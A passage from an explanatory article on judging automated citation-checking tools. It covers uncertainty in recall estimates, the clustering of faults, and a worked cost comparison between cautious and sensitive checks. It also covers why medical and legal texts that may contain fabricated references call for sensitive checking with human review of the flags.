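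In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the estimated recall of 61% depended on two faults found among 100 unflagged claims. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 0.6% to 7%, which means between 5 and 67 missed faults, so recall could be from 31% to 85%.

These calculations assume that faults occur independently, but faults often cluster. Three papers contained nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's study. We therefore learn less about an agent from a hundred claims in one article than from ten claims in each of ten articles.

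### Which mistake costs more

No single balance of recall and false alarms suits every article. Suppose an editor has 200 citations with 10 faults and can choose between two checks. The cautious one catches 90% of faults with 3% false alarms, and the sensitive one catches 99% with 25%. On average, the cautious check misses one fault and raises about 6 false alarms. The sensitive check misses 0.1 and raises about 48. If dismissing a false alarm costs 1 unit, the total costs are:

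| Cost of a missed fault | Cautious check | Sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 49 |
| 46 | 52 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 148 |

The sensitive check is worth using only if a missed fault is worse than about 46 false alarms. In a blog post about heat pumps, it probably isn't, because a reader can point out the mistake and the writer can correct it in a few minutes. But a false claim in a post that accuses someone of wrongdoing could do lasting harm.

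Checking 48 false alarms to catch one more fault is worthwhile when missing that fault could do serious harm. In medicine, a missed fault can affect treatment. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that fabricated references often appear in the review articles behind clinical guidelines. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A court brief that relies on a nonexistent case can also do serious damage.

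This calculation assumes that a person reads each flag. If the program deletes flagged claims instead, a false alarm could remove a correct warning about a drug from a medical text, or the case that decides the argument from a legal brief. High-stakes texts therefore need a sensitive check and enough time for someone to review what it flags. An editor with 48 false alarms and ten minutes may start dismissing flags unread, including the correct ones.
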